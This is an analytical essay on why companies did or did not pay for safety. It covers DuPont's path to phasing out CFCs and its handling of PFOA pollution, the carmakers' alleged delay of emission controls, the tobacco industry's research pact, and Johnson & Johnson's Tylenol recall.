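DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC replacements in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, and by 1980 it had identified several candidates. It stopped the search around 1981. The substitutes looked several times more expensive than CFCs, and Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that they "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". The threat of regulation was also fading. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed extending limits on CFCs beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organize a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. But the Reagan administration then took office and showed little interest in new rules.

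Part of the case for waiting was sound. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences put the likely ozone loss at 2% to 4%, where scientists had previously expected 10% to 15%. But that doesn't explain why DuPont abandoned its research, which would have prepared it for the evidence against CFCs growing stronger again. When the evidence did grow stronger, the company said it needed about five years to bring substitutes to market in volume. It might have done much of that work already if it had continued its research for another five years from 1981.

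DuPont supported some environmental laws. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chief executive in 1974, thought flat resistance to regulation was counterproductive. Under him, the company helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and in 1980 it broke with the rest of the chemical industry to support a law that made companies pay for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. It was more cooperative about general rules than about rules aimed at its own products.

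### Why DuPont asked for limits in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning each spring far more than predicted. CFC use was rising again by then, because growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam exceeded the decline in aerosol use.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling how continued growth in CFC use would affect the ozone layer. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials were also saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, director of the Alliance, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

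That September, DuPont issued a position statement, signed by its Freon director Joseph Glas, that supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. The company still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but it argued that scientists could not yet determine how much growth was safe and might not be able to for decades. It also acknowledged that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone enough reason to commercialize substitutes, and wrote that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective".

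The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs over about a decade. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban trade in goods made with CFCs, which made it hard for a producer to escape the limits by moving abroad. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, but it preferred this treaty to a faster American phase-out. Its support had also depended on American officials ensuring that the treaty gave European producers no advantage.

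### What an international rule did to the sums

CFC-11 and CFC-12, the most widely used types, were no longer very profitable, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. Maxwell and Briscoe put the projected price of the substitutes at 5 to 10 times that of CFCs. Most customers could easily afford that, but they would not pay it while CFCs were legal. Suppose the CFCs in a $600 refrigerator cost $2. A substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%. A manufacturer who switched alone would gain little, since shoppers can't see which refrigerant is inside. If every manufacturer had to switch, few households would go without a refrigerator because of the higher price.

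A hypothetical producer sells 100 units of CFCs at a profit of 0.5 each. It would earn 7 per unit on a substitute, but fewer customers would buy the substitute at its higher price.

| Situation | What customers buy from the firm | Profit before investment |
|---|---|---|
| Every producer sells CFCs | 100 units of CFCs | 50 |
| The firm switches alone | nothing, because rivals still sell CFCs | 0 |
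| A rule makes every producer switch | 40 units of the substitute | 280 |

If the firm switches alone, D is 50, its entire profit. If everyone has to switch, D falls to zero and the firm earns 230 more than before. The extra profit works like B in the decision rule, except that customers pay it because the law has removed the cheaper choice, whether or not they care about ozone. The new plants would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which raised C but also kept smaller companies out and left the market to a handful of large producers.

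DuPont's support for the treaty was partly a case of raising rivals' costs, but the rivals it hurt were mostly small producers, particularly in developing countries. The large European companies also stood to gain, but they were slow to support the treaty because they suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough.

Limits on CFCs could also make them more profitable, since a cap on supply pushes up prices. In August 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported an EPA projection that the protocol and the resulting shortages would bring the five American producers about $7 billion in profits. It also cited an analyst's figure that DuPont's CFC profits were 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986. The cap can't have directly caused that rise, because it did not begin until July 1989. *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting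 Chemicals* (Hembra, 1989), Senate testimony by an official of Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reported that American output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew by 11% and 14% in 1987.

### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Heckert, by then chairman, refused by letter on 4 March. He reaffirmed the 1975 pledge but wrote that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

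On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by as much as 6% in winter. Until then models had mostly predicted losses in the distant future. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel, and it is unclear whether Heckert knew its findings when writing to the senators. McFarland and Steed recommended cutting production. Senior managers agreed within a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs as substitutes became available, with 2000 as its goal.

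DuPont said it acted because of the science. Heckert said that as soon as hard evidence appeared, "we didn't hesitate to act", and another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. In 2007 DuPont still told Congress that it had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally". The letter of 4 March gives this account some support, because DuPont probably would not have let its chairman defend CFCs in writing 20 days before announcing a phase-out if it had already planned one for commercial reasons.

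But other companies read the same findings and reacted differently. Falkner points out that the panel did not call for any particular policy, and that DuPont could have kept defending the protocol's 50% cut as a reasonable precaution, as most CFC users did. Even if Bedsole's recollection is accurate, it matters less than it seems to, because DuPont had worked out the commercial side in 1986, and by 1988 its managers already believed the future of the business lay in substitutes.

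DuPont also expected the law to tighten. By the summer of 1988, a Senate bill proposed a 95% phase-out by 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out in September, six months after DuPont announced its own. Inside the company, the vice-president for external affairs argued that if DuPont didn't announce first, its competitors would. A manager at ICI, the large British producer, was unimpressed by the announcement and said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually be phased out.

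DuPont also saw a commercial opportunity in the change. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes Glas as saying that when regulation is about to remove 70% of a $3 billion market, "there is a tremendous market potential". In 1988, though, profit from substitutes was still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont's main candidate, a chlorine-free compound called HFC-134a, was at least five years from market and could still fail its safety tests. Another promising substitute, a solvent for the electronics industry, had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

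In 1981, with no law in sight and the evidence weakening, DuPont stopped work on substitutes. In 1986 it faced a serious threat of American regulation and saw a profitable way out of CFCs, but scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole, and it asked only for a limit on emissions. By March 1988 the commercial case had changed little, but the evidence had changed a great deal, and so had the likely speed of regulation. Science therefore probably explains why DuPont moved from a limit to a phase-out, and why it did so that month, but it doesn't explain well why the company was ready to do so. The same findings would probably not have led to the same decision in 1981, when DuPont had no treaty to bind its rivals and no substitute it could hope to sell.

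Expired patents are another popular explanation for DuPont's turn against CFCs, but the timing fits poorly. CFCs went on sale around 1930, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the basic patents had expired decades before 1986. Overcapacity was a much more recent problem. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the industry had backed the protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs and companies could now market more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence, though they had an obvious reason to deny it. Patents may still have mattered as a reward for switching, since companies could patent new ways of making and using the substitutes.

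### Did DuPont already have the substitutes?

Europeans had some reason to suspect that DuPont had made a breakthrough on CFC substitutes. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a process for making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives around the time of the protocol. If the company already had finished substitutes, supporting the protocol cost it very little.

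In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023) tested this idea by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of the 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. A program searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. The yearly counts were low and flat until 1987, then rose steeply.

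Patenting might have grown in the 1990s for unrelated reasons, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with chemicals that the treaty did not affect. These came from a list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but do not deplete the ozone layer. Dugoua picked the 28 whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987, and subtracted their change from the change in the substitutes. By this estimate, the protocol led to about 21 extra patents per substitute per year between 1988 and 1992, a rise of almost 400% over the earlier average of 5.4. Articles rose by 576%.

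Those figures are probably too high, because 40% of the patents name more than one molecule and the method counts those patents more than once. Dugoua's second method treats the 14 substitutes as a single unit and compares it with a weighted blend of pollutants that matched it before the treaty. This gives a rise of 135% in patents and 177% in articles, so both still more than doubled.

The timing of the patents also gives little support to the suspicion that companies had kept substitutes secret. Several companies were working on the same molecules, so a firm with hidden inventions would have rushed to file once the treaty made them valuable, before a competitor did. Instead, the monthly counts rose gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. About 87% of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. One sign of a head start is that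 DuPont and its American rival Allied filed some patents in the weeks after the signing that later inventors cited heavily. But most of DuPont's patents on substitutes came after 1989.

The study provides weaker evidence about what caused the increase. The comparison chemicals were unaffected by the treaty, but also by the Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's own announcement, both of which came six months later. Dugoua examined consumer pressure separately and found that patents also rose sharply for six substitutes with purely industrial uses. But the estimate still combines the effects of the treaty, its later amendments, the national laws that followed and the new science.

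Even so, the results make it unlikely that DuPont had substitutes ready in 1987. It had known of suitable molecules for years, but it still had to learn how to make them cheaply and prove them safe. Like its competitors, it did most of that work after governments agreed to limit CFCs.

### What went against DuPont

DuPont's plan for a profitable transition only partly worked, as Congress taxed away some of the profit. In 1989 the EPA was considering fees or auctions to capture the windfall from scarce CFCs. Hembra advised that new legislation would be safer, because courts might overturn a scheme the agency devised alone. Congress passed a tax that year, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, though Maxwell and Briscoe place it in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. The tax started at $1.37 a pound, about twice the price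 of the CFCs themselves, and reached $3.10 in 1995, according to ILSR, an American non-profit. Since the cap was going to push prices up anyway, the tax mostly moved money from the producers to the Treasury.

Many customers also found that they didn't need DuPont. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business and the hardest type to replace. At first they insisted they could not do without it. Then in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm, Petroferm, announced a cleaner derived from natural products, and others redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. One environmental manager said of the industry's decision not to wait for DuPont, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace." World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

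European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than DuPont's preferred replacements. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the household market. DuPont and the other chemical companies kept most of the commercial refrigeration market, which was larger.

The third problem was the substitutes. DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). Their hydrogen makes most of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere, but they still contain some chlorine. DuPont argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs for longer. Congress nevertheless decided in 1990 to end HCFCs by 2030, but DuPont won long deadlines for them in the international negotiations.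 Another substitute, HFC-134a, does not harm ozone but is a powerful greenhouse gas.

Maxwell and Briscoe still see the treaty as a substantial benefit for the large producers. Falkner is more sceptical, concluding that the industry "never found a win-win solution" because it lost a profitable niche and incurred high costs to replace it. Neither account includes figures for what DuPont eventually earned from substitutes, so it is hard to choose between them. For the decision rule, though, the 1986 forecast matters more than the result, and that forecast was good.

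### How much did DuPont pay?

CFCs made up 2.2% of DuPont's revenue in 1986 and employed 0.9% of its staff. DuPont could have left the business at any time after 1974 without endangering the company. In 1989 its German competitor Hoechst, which got only 0.5% of its revenue from CFCs, set an earlier phase-out deadline than DuPont's, and it stopped production in 1994. A small stake makes leaving easier, but it doesn't explain when DuPont left, because its stake was also small in 1975.

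DuPont did bear costs after 1986. It spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, without knowing whether they would pass their safety tests. By committing to a full phase-out, it also gave up the chance to sell scarce CFCs at high prices for as long as the original protocol allowed. The journalist Simson Garfinkel reported that DuPont refused when developing countries asked to buy its CFC plants, though selling them might also have created competition for its substitutes.

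DuPont's commitment had limits. In January 1990 it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that DuPont had adopted 1996 as its own deadline less than two years after that testimony. The company later planned to stop production in 1994, but by then car makers were short of coolant for older vehicles, and the American government asked it to keep producing CFCs for another year.

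DuPont therefore paid only part of the cost of safety, and paid it late. For the first 12 years, when it would have had to act alone, it did very little apart from some research, which it abandoned. In 1986 it became willing to accept limits that also applied to its rivals. Its March 1988 announcement went further than the law required, and is the best evidence that DuPont would sometimes pay more than it had to. But by then it expected the law to catch up, and expected to lead the market the law would create.

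## Do dominant firms pay when no rival is pressing them?

DuPont gave up CFCs only once it expected its rivals to give them up too. If competition had held the company back, it should have been more careful in a business where rivals mattered less. Teflon, its non-stick plastic, offers a test because DuPont owned a famous trademark and could charge for it. In its papers from the 1980s on Teflon's worst hazard, DuPont discussed lawsuits, engineering and its public image, but no competitor.

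The hazard was perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which DuPont called C8. It stabilizes the chemical reaction that produces Teflon, but it hardly breaks down in nature and stays in human blood for years. From 1951 DuPont bought PFOA from 3M and used it at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, the air and landfills. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents that surfaced in lawsuits to reconstruct why DuPont released it.

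### What DuPont knew by 1984

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in exposed workers, and in 1979 the company's laboratory reported that the chemical had killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that PFOA builds up in the body.

In 1981, 3M warned DuPont that the fetuses of rats exposed to PFOA during pregnancy had eye defects. DuPont moved its female workers away from the chemical and monitored the babies of seven who had been pregnant while working with it. Two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, but the 29% rate was above the 20% that DuPont considered alarming under its own guidelines. The company did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

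DuPont's scientists later became less worried about PFOA. *C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), an internal memo, has an attached chronology stating that studies completed in March 1982 found that PFOA did not cause birth defects. The accompanying charts described it as moderately toxic and not a carcinogen. DuPont did not learn until 1988 that it caused cancer in animals. So in 1984 the company knew that a toxic chemical was accumulating in people, but did not know what decades of low exposure would do to them.

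### The meeting of May 1984

In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant. On 21 May it learned that PFOA had reached the water systems of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. Managers met in Wilmington, Delaware, the next day. According to Shapira and Zingales, the managers could stop using PFOA, keep using it but reduce emissions, or carry on as before.

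A system to burn the PFOA in the plant's dryer exhaust would cost about $1 million to install and $1 million a year to run, or roughly 15 cents per pound of product. Scrubbing the PFOA out would cost more, but might pay for itself if DuPont could reuse what it recovered.

Schmid recorded a consensus that PFOA posed no health hazard at low exposure and that the deciding issues were the company's image and liability. The managers reasoned that DuPont was already liable for 32 years of emissions, so they considered only the liability they would add from then on. Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to ask for total elimination and the product group to answer that the business could not afford it, but thought the costs looked small for the company as a whole. Since DuPont could easily have paid, the Teflon managers' "cannot afford" meant that their own division would earn less.

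The original documents suggest a slower and less deliberate failure than Shapira and Zingales describe. In their account, DuPont chose to continue without abatement and more than doubled its use of PFOA. Their source for the doubling is EWG, an American environmental campaign group that cited company records. Schmid's memo records no final decision. It includes a forecast that air emissions from one Teflon process would rise from 12,000 to 25,200 pounds a year as production expanded. But Zipfel (1987), in *C-8 Reduction & Control Programs*, an internal review, put the plant's total releases at 50,100 pounds in 1983 and 51,900 in 1986, a rise of only 4%. Air emissions had grown by 28%, while releases to water had fallen.

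DuPont had also planned to do more than it did. Its *C-8 in Off-Plant Water Systems* (1984), a set of charts prepared a month after the meeting, proposed pursuing incineration and completely replacing PFOA in another Teflon process by mid-1985. By 1987 the replacement had reached 15%, and Zipfel forecast 30% by 1990. The substitute slowed one production stage by 30% to 40% and caused quality problems, and DuPont expected it to accumulate in blood too. The managers at the 1987 review agreed that business needs should determine the pace. Meanwhile, PFOA in Lubeck's water had risen from 1.1–1.5 parts per billion to 1.9. DuPont later chose 1 part per billion as its own guideline for communities. The 1987 reading was about 475 times the current federal limit of 4 parts per trillion.

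In 1984 DuPont approved some abatement measures, including about $320,000 to eliminate waste ponds that were contaminating Lubeck's aquifer, but it kept postponing those that would cut production.

### The 19% calculation

Shapira and Zingales ask whether polluting was the profitable choice, even for managers who correctly foresaw what DuPont would eventually pay. Their calculation includes no rival, so D in the decision rule is zero, and they only need to compare the cost of abatement with the expected punishment, both in 1984 dollars.

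The incinerator's cost is $18.8 million in 1984 dollars, using an interest rate of 5.6% after inflation. The punishment is the sum of what DuPont paid between 1997 and 2017, with each payment discounted at 9.8% a year, the rate on short-term government debt in 1984. The right-hand column below shows the discounted payments.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
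| 2005 | Class action, including a health study and medical monitoring | about $457 million | about $64 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the EPA | $16.5 million | about $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million | about $31 million |
| Total | | about $1.14 billion | about $97 million |

Abatement would have cost $18.8 million, so with the cost of the sanctions rounded to $100 million, it would have paid only if the chance of punishment was above about 19%. Stopping PFOA altogether would not have paid even if punishment had been certain, because it would have put at risk profits of $100 million to $200 million a year. Those profits were worth about $1.1 billion in 1984 money by the study's estimate, 11 times the cost of the sanctions.

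Shapira and Zingales equate $1 billion in 2017 with $100 million in 1984 to show the effect of delay. The comparison is loose because two-thirds of the $100 million comes from the payments in 2005. A $1 billion sanction paid entirely in 2017 would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984, which would raise the break-even chance to about 41%.

The 19% also depends on other assumptions. The $18.8 million implies an incinerator that runs forever. If it had run only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, it would have cost about $15 million, and the break-even chance would be about 15%. But the incinerator would have treated only exhaust air, which accounted for about a quarter of the plant's releases in 1983. If it had prevented half of the eventual sanctions, the break-even chance would be 38%.

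Abatement was clearly worthwhile for society. Shapira and Zingales put the health costs at $369 million in 1984 dollars, counting only six diseases among 70,000 local people and leaving out environmental damage. Preventing even a tenth of that harm would have been worth about twice the incinerator's cost.

### How likely did punishment look?

No document shows how likely DuPont's managers thought they were to be punished. Shapira and Zingales argue that the managers' estimate was almost certainly below 19%, because DuPont's punishment depended on several unlikely events. The Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died, were the first to sue, and they found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files. DuPont's staff had written unguarded emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them. West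 Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced the health data for the larger settlement in 2017. Four independent events with a 50% chance each would all happen only about 6% of the time.

This probably understates the danger as it looked in 1984. Any real outcome seems improbable when described in this much detail, and DuPont could have been punished in other ways, such as after an employee informed the EPA. But few of those would have cost it as much. The EPA's 1991 offer of reduced penalties for late reports of chemical risks is better evidence that companies rarely expected regulators to find out. It drew 11,000 reports, four times as many as the agency had received in the previous 15 years.

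A second uncertainty is how large a punishment DuPont expected. As evidence of what managers believed in the 1980s, Shapira and Zingales cite a description of PFOA in the company's files as its "number one legal issue", but elsewhere they date that realization to the early 1990s. The files come from lawsuits, so they contain what opponents asked for and found useful. They also show that different departments knew different things. After questioning a later chief executive under oath, Bilott thought the executive had not known the worst.

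Shapira and Zingales accept that the papers do not clearly show senior managers choosing to harm people. In Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pollute*, a DuPont spokesman said the company had acted in the good-faith belief that low exposure was harmless, and that juries had not heard evidence on whether PFOA caused the illnesses. Zingales called this "highly misleading", because both sides had agreed to accept the conclusions of an independent science panel, which linked PFOA to the six diseases in 2012. The 1984 memo gives the good-faith defence some support, but the defence is harder to believe for later years, since executives refused in 1991 to pay for more research and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

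The calculation shows that a well-informed, profit-seeking DuPont could have chosen to pollute, but it does not prove that the managers made that calculation. They may have taken a convenient view of the science and avoided testing it.

### Why the usual deterrents failed

Lawsuits failed mainly because they came so late. Neighbours could not sue over PFOA, a chemical they had never heard of, and DuPont worked to keep them from learning about it. A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to put in writing, and when a memo about PFOA's effects circulated in 1994, staff had to return numbered copies for shredding. Even when victims sue, companies often pay them extra for secrecy, which keeps later victims from finding out.

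Regulation depended on the same information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to draft, created the first comprehensive federal system for assessing chemicals, but exempted those already on sale, including PFOA. The EPA could not order tests or impose limits on these without evidence of a substantial risk. The companies held most of the evidence, and they had to report it only if they judged the risk substantial. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports hard to connect. When readings exceeded its guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. Congress did not end the exemption for older chemicals until 2016.

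In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of failing to report that PFOA had contaminated drinking water and passed from at least one employee to her unborn child (Goldblatt 2004, *DuPont faces fine over C-8 reporting*). DuPont denied wrongdoing and settled the following year for $16.5 million, at most about two months of the profit that managers had thought was at risk in 1984.

The threat to DuPont's reputation was weak because the victims were not its customers. The factory's pollution of the river did not affect how well a frying pan worked, so buyers had little reason to stop buying. Near the plant, DuPont was the largest employer and advertiser. Local journalists avoided the story, and people walked out of a restaurant when the Tennants came in.

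Executives had little to fear for their own careers either. By the time national newspapers took up the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 members of the 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched press coverage up to 2015 and found that it linked only one of the executives in the internal papers, the medical director, to PFOA by name. The Wall Street Journal's obituary of Richard Heckert, who sat on that board and later announced that DuPont would stop making CFCs, praised his environmental record.

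### 3M leaves and DuPont starts making PFOA

3M (2000) announced on 16 May 2000 that it would stop making the family of chemicals that included PFOA and the closely related PFOS, which went into its Scotchgard stain repellents. The products brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, and about 1,500 of its 71,000 employees worked on them. 3M expected a one-time charge of about $200 million. It said the products were safe and that it was acting on "principles of responsible environmental management".

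3M may have been responding to regulatory pressure, rather than choosing to pay for safety, when it decided to phase out chemicals used in its Scotchgard line. No law required it to stop and no rival had done so first, but two days after the announcement the EPA said it had pressed the company to find a solution after 3M's own tests pointed to a possible risk (Barboza, 2000, *EPA says it pressured 3M over Scotchgard chemical*). EHS Today's *3M To Phase Out Chemicals Used in Scotchgard Line* also reported negotiations between the two, and Shapira and Zingales add that a 3M employee had taken concerns to the regulator.

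The two explanations are compatible. 3M could have fought the EPA for years, as DuPont had over CFCs, and it did not. But by 2000 the EPA already had data showing that the chemicals persisted in the environment and accumulated in people, so 3M could no longer assume that punishment was unlikely or decades away. Investors seemed to approve, as 3M's shares rose by $4.125 to $90.06 on the day, according to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*, although other news may have contributed.

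DuPont still needed PFOA after 3M, its supplier, decided to stop making it. *Notes from Meeting with Doug Hayes from DuPont on 12/4/02* (Goodermote, 2002) records that DuPont told a customer in December 2002 that it was building a plant to make the chemical itself. It also records that the EPA had been asking many questions about PFOA since 3M's exit. So DuPont made a new investment in PFOA when the danger of punishment was much more obvious than in 1984, and after the Tennants had sued.

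3M's exit still mattered, though not in the way the company had announced, because its press release alerted Bilott to the existence of PFOA. The resulting lawsuits eventually made the chemical expensive for DuPont, which stopped using it in 2013. They also exposed 3M to liability, and it settled pollution claims against it for $850 million in 2018.

### Did American carmakers agree to delay pollution controls?

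DuPont could neglect its neighbours on its own, but rivals may also agree not to compete on safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution controls.

The dispute was over a simple device that returns unburned fuel from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft, to the engine instead of letting it escape. General Motors had developed it, and it cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to Time magazine. American manufacturers produced 8.6 million cars worth more than $17.5 billion in 1966, or about $2,000 each, so the device added at most about 0.5% to the average price.

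The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which 14 other states joined, alleged that the carmakers shared patents under a 1955 agreement and had agreed to install controls only on a date they all accepted. In 1961 they allegedly agreed to hold back the crankcase device outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it to the 1962 models and some companies were willing to. Over the next two years, the states said, the companies also delayed an improved version that California planned to require.

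In General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), the carmakers said in their defence that they had begun working together because Californian officials pressed them to, and that they shared the results openly and without royalties. They argued that they needed common methods to measure exhaust gases, and that no manufacturer could gain by acting alone, because the controls added to a car's cost and affected its performance without helping to sell it. They also pointed out that they had fitted crankcase controls to cars sold in California two model years before the state required them.

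The argument about buyers is sound. A driver who pays $10 for cleaner exhaust gets almost none of the benefit, so B, the profit from visible safety, is close to zero. But that also means there was little competition to suppress, so it is unclear why the companies would need an agreement on dates. One plausible reason is that a single manufacturer fitting a device would have shown regulators that it was practical for everyone. This fits the Justice Department's claim, reported by Time, that executives had called new exhaust controls for all 1966 models technologically impossible, and gave way only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

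No court decided whether the delay happened. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) records that a grand jury investigated for 18 months and returned no indictment. The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree barred the companies from continuing the cooperation the government objected to, but they refused to admit liability. States and cities then sued, but according to the 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, they conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. An appeals court dismissed the remaining claims in 1976 because competition law offered no remedy for environmental harm, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The evidence makes a joint delay plausible, but it is much weaker than the evidence about PFOA.

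### The tobacco companies' understanding

The evidence against the American cigarette companies is stronger because a judge heard it at trial and made findings. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the manufacturers had violated a racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. It also found that they had an understanding that no company would do its own biological research on smoking and health or use health claims to compete with the others.

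*The Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*, a November 1968 paper listed in a U.S. Department of Justice document on the case, argued that the company should do its own biological research. Its researchers argued this partly because they believed competitors had begun to do so despite a gentlemen's agreement. The paper is one piece of evidence that the agreement existed, but it also suggests that the agreement was fragile and that the fear of falling behind was pushing companies back towards research.

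The defendants denied the charges. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) argued that the government had not met the requirements of the racketeering law, and that the law did not allow the remedies the government sought. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* reports that the appeals court upheld some findings and set others aside, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal in 2010. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* did not apply to one manufacturer, Liggett, or to two industry bodies.

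Cigarettes, unlike car exhaust, are most dangerous to the people who buy them. A company that could show its cigarettes were less deadly would probably have gained many smokers, so B could have been large, and an agreement among cigarette makers would have had far more competition to suppress than one among carmakers. But a company that advertised a safer cigarette would also have admitted that its other brands were dangerous, and might have had to defend that admission in court. If every manufacturer kept quiet, none had to choose between losing smokers to a safer rival and making that admission.

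### Which harms did these companies pay to prevent?

DuPont took much more care with its own workers than with the plant's neighbours. From 1979 it limited the PFOA that workers could breathe, and it later tested their blood and gave them respirators and ventilated hoods. Among the workers with the highest blood levels, the average fell from 7.66 parts per million in 1981 to 5.96 in 1985, then rose to 6.57 in 1986. In 1987 Zipfel listed no exposure limit for the public.

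The company was handling the same chemical in the same years, so neither wealth nor competition can explain the difference. Workers had much heavier exposure, which was a good reason to start with them. They could also have connected an illness to the plant, because they knew where they worked and, by 1987, what was in their blood, while the people drinking Lubeck's water did not know they were exposed.

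The crankcase device offers a similar comparison. Carmakers fitted it to 1961 models in California, where smog was a public issue and officials were demanding action and had started to write rules. They fitted the same inexpensive part to 1963 models in the rest of the country.

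## What happened to firms that held a stricter standard than their rivals?

Some firms have held a stricter safety standard than their rivals, at least for a while. Under the decision rule, such a firm immediately pays the safeguard's cost (C) and loses profit to rivals (D). Any gain comes later, if customers reward the firm or the law forces its rivals to follow. How hard it is to bear the loss until then depends partly on whether buyers notice that the firm's product is safer.

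### Johnson & Johnson recalls Tylenol

Someone put cyanide into Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules on sale in and around Chicago, and in late September 1982 the poison killed seven people. The painkiller, made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, led its market by a wide margin. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), an account in Fortune magazine, put Tylenol's share at 35% of a $1 billion market and its contribution at 15% to 20% of the parent company's profits. Any drug maker could produce the active ingredient, so the company was mostly selling the brand.

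By the second day Johnson & Johnson had good evidence that the Tylenol capsules had not been poisoned in its factories, because the poisoned ones came from two plants in different states. James Burke, the chairman, still wanted to recall all the Extra-Strength capsules. The FBI advised against it because a recall might encourage the poisoner, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) feared that it would cause more public anxiety than it relieved. The FDA changed its mind on 5 October, after what looked like a copycat poisoning in California, and the company recalled every Tylenol capsule in the country, about 31 million bottles.

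The recall cost about $100 million before taxes, and third-quarter earnings fell to 51 cents a share from 78 cents a year earlier. Burke thought the decisions would have been much harder if Tylenol had been a separate company. Meanwhile American Home Products ran two plants around the clock to make a rival drug, Anacin-3.

Tylenol's market share fell from 37% to 7%, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). On 11 November, 43 days after the first deaths, the company presented a new package with three seals. The best available recovery figures come from a weak source, the public-relations site Everything PR, which says Tylenol regained about 80% of its former share within a year and its full position in about three. That roughly fits contemporary reports. Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) described public confidence as restored after a year, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol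 Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* reported in 1986 that the brand had regained its lead.

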